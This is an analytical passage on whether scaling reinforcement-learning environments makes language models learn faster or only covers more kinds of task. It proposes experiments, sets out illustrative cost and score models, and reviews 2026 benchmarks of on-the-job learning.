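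The outsiders then measure how often a model succeeds on its first attempt and how many attempts it needs before it solves, say, 80% of fresh tasks in the family. The model may keep notes, but its weights stay fixed. The outsiders test people new to the software in the same way, through the same interface. The number of attempts matters because a developer can raise scores with more simulated practice. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, warned that apparent progress on benchmarks where experience is easy to generate need not mean better sample efficiency.

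At the 36 cents per rollout estimated earlier for Beam, 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would cost about $2.3 million. Repeating this for three selections at each of the four levels of variety would bring the total to roughly $27 million. The environments would cost far more: 10,000 families at $20,000 each, the price of a simple website copy, would come to $200 million. Almost no one could afford the full experiment except the companies that have already bought the environments. The human comparison would cost only $300,000, with ten people each spending ten hours on each of 100 families at $30 an hour.

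### What each side should expect to see

The numbers below are invented. For coverage, suppose that the world contains 20,000 kinds of family. The model succeeds at its first attempt 80% of the time in a kind it has trained on and 20% of the time in any other, so its average first-attempt success after training on $N$ kinds is

$$S(N) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{N}{20{,}000}$$

To illustrate transfer, suppose that every tenfold increase in the number of environment families raises first-attempt success by 10 percentage points and halves the practice needed for a new family. Suppose also that a human newcomer needs ten attempts.

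| Training families | Coverage: first-attempt success | Coverage: attempts to learn an uncovered family | Transfer: first-attempt success | Transfer: attempts to learn a new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 160 | 20% | 160 |
| 100 | 20.3% | 160 | 30% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 160 | 40% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 160 | 50% | 20 |

With 10,000 families, the two models have identical first-attempt scores, so someone who tested only the finished models could not tell them apart. The shapes of their first-attempt curves differ in this example, but shape isn't a reliable guide either, because a developer that covers the most popular kinds of work first can get a steady rise from coverage alone.

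The number of attempts a model needs is a better test, provided the testers exclude families with a close relative in training. With 10,000 training families, the coverage model needs almost no practice on half the test families and 160 attempts on each of the others, so its average across all of them is about 80. That is half of what it needed with ten training families, although it has not become any better at learning.

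How steeply the practice requirement falls matters as much as whether it falls. Write the number of attempts as

$$K(N) = K(10)\left(\frac{N}{10}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

In the transfer column, $\gamma$ is about 0.3, and the model would match the human newcomer after 100,000 families. If $\gamma$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in families would reduce the practice needed by only a fifth, and the model would need about ten trillion families to do so. Transfer would be real, but Patel would be right in practice. The curve might also fall for a while and then flatten, as in Millidge's failure scenario.

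### The nearest experiments so far

Sancaktar and colleagues held the number of problems fixed, but compared only one environment with four. Zhu and colleagues tested many more environments with their picture puzzles. Under their fixed budget, each environment got less practice as the collection grew, so they also ran a version in which every environment supplied 256 problems and the budget grew too. Success in held-out environments still peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments, then fell to 23.6% with 160. Success in familiar environments fell from 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160.

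Too little practice per environment therefore can't be the whole explanation. This result counts against the view that more environments always help, though it comes from a small model and from puzzles shown as pictures, which interfere with one another more than text does. The 36.4% is also hard to reconcile with the 21.0% that the same model scored on held-out single-answer puzzles after training on the researchers' best 30 environments, so the decline is probably more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

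*Agent-World* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for text-based tool use. Going from no training environments to nearly 2,000 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. About half the total gain came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. If the number of tasks grew with the number of environments, more practice could explain part of the improvement.

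The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments, but that the gains soon run out if the environments are too similar. It also describes AutoEnv, a system that generates environments with different rules. As these became more varied, the best single strategy fell further behind one that adapted to each environment. A good test should therefore include very different families of environments, so that a model can't do well with one routine.

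### Measuring the distance from training

An optimist who sees a low score can say that the test was unreasonably far from training, and a sceptic who sees a high one can say that it was too close. The probing test that Zhang and colleagues use to tell environments apart might help, because it also gives a distance between any two environments $E$ and $E'$:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\,P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

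Here $\pi$ is a way of probing the environment, $\Pi$ is the set of probes allowed, $z_{1:H}$ is the record of the first $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how much the two distributions of records differ. A test family's distance from training would be its distance from the nearest training family. But the formula uses the probe that reveals the *largest* difference, so if $D$ is the total variation distance, the new colour scheme that was enough to make an environment count as new also puts it at the maximum distance.

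Comparing descriptions works badly too. Zhu and colleagues chose 30 training environments whose written descriptions were as different as possible, and held-out performance improved by only 2.8% relative to the untrained model. Choosing by differences in the code produced a gain of 19.5%. Their own method, based on abilities and conflicts, produced a gain of 40.3%, but it relied on GPT-5's labels for the abilities, which people could still dispute. That is a good reason for both sides to rank the test families in advance, even if crudely.

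### Earlier proposals

After DeepMind published XLand, Alexander Meulemans, David Lindner and Florian Dorner proposed looking for scaling laws for generalization in reinforcement learning. Researchers would keep the algorithm the same and vary the complexity of the problems, the size of the model, the compute and the amount of data. They would then work out how much compute an agent needs to reach a given level on unfamiliar problems. For an agent with $|A|$ possible actions, $|S|$ states and $|G|$ games, the number of fixed strategies is

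$$|A|^{|S|\,|G|}$$

With four actions, ten states and three games, there are about $10^{18}$ strategies, and a fourth game multiplies that number by about a million. The proposers called this a severe overestimate of the difficulty, because similar states and games call for similar actions. They suggested trying simple two-dimensional worlds first to find out whether such laws exist.

Their proposal treats variety as making a problem harder, while Amodei and Greenblatt expect it to produce a better learner. Both could be true. One reader of the proposal suggested measuring how many tasks a given increase in variety can replace. If 100,000 tasks from 1,000 families taught a model as much as 300,000 tasks from 100 families, then having ten times as many families would make up for having a third as many tasks. A developer could use that ratio to decide what to buy.

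Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, thinks researchers have trouble learning from the field's results. In his view, every paper on a new algorithm implies that gains on its benchmarks will transfer to some "hidden challenge problem" that nobody specifies. Readers can't check this, so they keep using variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old. He doubts that researchers will agree on challenge problems, and recommends testing on a very large number of benchmarks instead. He admits that these might all be poor stand-ins for what people care about, and that even 50 repeated runs can be too few for a reliable comparison.

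His pessimism about challenge problems may not apply here, because Amodei and Patel both care about how quickly a model becomes useful at work it hasn't practised. But his statistical worry does apply. If the difference between two copies varies across families with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean difference over 100 test families has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$ points. That is enough to detect a five-point difference between those particular copies, but another training run might have produced different copies.

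### Benchmarks for learning on the job

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure something like the second curve. One is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the board-game test mentioned earlier. The model plays ten games, keeps notes, and knows that only the last two games count. Epoch AI compares its score with that of a run of only two games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more of the 21 objectives in one setting with ten games than with two, and other frontier models had achieved two or three more.

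A single harness setting can matter about as much. The harness compresses a model's history when it exceeds a length limit chosen by the testers. With a lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The human comparison may also overstate how much people learned, because Epoch AI measures their improvement from their first two games, which they knew wouldn't count.

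Testers also have to decide which discoveries count as learning. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it found a way to use one card to avoid most of the game's difficulties with travel and fatigue. The best human player had done the same. Epoch AI understandably banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning, although a good learner should arguably spot such shortcuts.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) covers more kinds of work, with 134 tasks ranging from theorem proving to professional office work. On each task, an agent can keep submitting attempts and getting feedback for at least 12 hours. To compare learning speeds, ByteDance Seed took 18 tasks on which successive models started at similar levels and measured how much each model improved in two hours. Among models released between September 2025 and May 2026, the learning speed of the best ones nearly doubled every three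 months, which would be about a sixfold increase over eight months.

Amodei's side would expect this result, and the similar starting scores remove much of the advantage of already knowing the answer. But a faster model can make more attempts in two hours. GPT-5.5 made 247 scored attempts over 12 hours on one problem about gravitational waves. Plotting improvement against attempts instead of hours would show how much of the gain came from learning more from each attempt.

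*The Agent's First Day* (2026) comes closer to testing Patel's complaint. It puts agents in a simulated workplace where jobs of varying urgency keep arriving. Agents have to look for important information they aren't given, and are supposed to draw general lessons from earlier tasks. Leading agents were weak at exploring and at learning as they went. As with the board game, a developer could now build many similar workplaces for practice, which would make a later improvement harder to interpret.

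### What outsiders can check

Without a laboratory's cooperation, the simplest check is whether scores fall on a newly written test, as they did when Cognition replaced its coding benchmark. But scores can also fall because the new test is harder, and a small fall can mislead too. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) compared models trained on a benchmark's official training problems with models trained directly on its test problems, and their scores were nearly the same. By the usual standard, the first group had generalized almost perfectly, yet such models struggled when the researchers changed the difficulty, the kind of problem or the assumed facts.

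Test writers could keep the public and sealed problems about equally difficult by writing one large test, publishing a random half and sealing the rest. If models gained 30 points on the published half over the next year and 22 on the sealed half, exposure to the published problems would account for about 8 points of the gain. But developers could also learn the format from the published half and train models on similar problems. That would raise both scores, so the 8-point gap would understate how much of the gain came from coverage.

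Companies could test models on private software that has never appeared online. A low score could have different causes. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* separates failures to understand an unfamiliar format from failures to understand what actions do. Better harnesses may fix the first kind, while the second is closer to what Patel means. A high score is also ambiguous, because many in-house programs imitate popular ones. The company could change a few rules so that ordinary habits fail, for example by making an approved expense lock the whole month's accounts. It should also give new employees the same tasks, since some private software confuses everyone. After sending the tasks to a developer's servers, the company can't be certain that the developer won't train a later model on them.

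A third indicator is how much training a new skill takes. Researchers could take successive open models, train each one in the same sealed environment and count the rollouts needed to reach 80% success. A steady fall in that number would be good evidence of faster learning, though larger models and better pre-training could also cause the fall. The price of adding a skill is a worse measure, because it can fall when chips and software clones get cheaper, or rise when the developer has finished the easy skills and moved on to harder ones.

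Falling demand for environments that teach ordinary office skills would be even weaker evidence. Purchases are a poor guide to what developers expect, and both transfer and coverage could explain a decline. A developer might stop buying spreadsheet environments because its models now learn such programs unaided, or because it already has a copy of every program its customers use. It might also have started generating the environments itself. If purchases stopped but models kept improving on programs that nobody had copied, coverage would be a less convincing explanation.

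### Results that would embarrass each side

A flat second curve would be the worst result for Amodei and for Barnett's group. If a model trained on 10,000 families needed as much practice in a new one as a model trained on ten, its high scores elsewhere would be no reason to expect another 10,000 to make it learn faster. They could reasonably ask for more families only if they had said beforehand how quickly they expected the amount of practice needed to fall. A decline like the one in Zhu and colleagues' puzzles would be more awkward for them if it appeared in a large model with plenty of compute.

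Patel's and Sutskever's arguments would be much weaker if a model with fixed weights learned an outsider's private program in about as many attempts as a human newcomer, and if models trained on more environment families needed fewer attempts. Patel could still fairly say that the model forgets everything afterwards unless something saves its notes, but he could no longer say that advance practice is pointless for a model that can learn on the job.

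Greenblatt suspects that persistence transfers better than judgment. If he is right, the amount of practice needed should fall faster in families of environments with automatic graders than in families where experts judge the work. An equal fall in both would be evidence against his view.

If the copy that gets no practice learned new families as quickly as the copy trained on 10,000, both Amodei and Patel would be partly wrong. Current methods could produce a fast learner, as Amodei says, but he would be wrong about what the environments contribute. Much of the spending on environments would have been wasted, as Patel says, but for a different reason.
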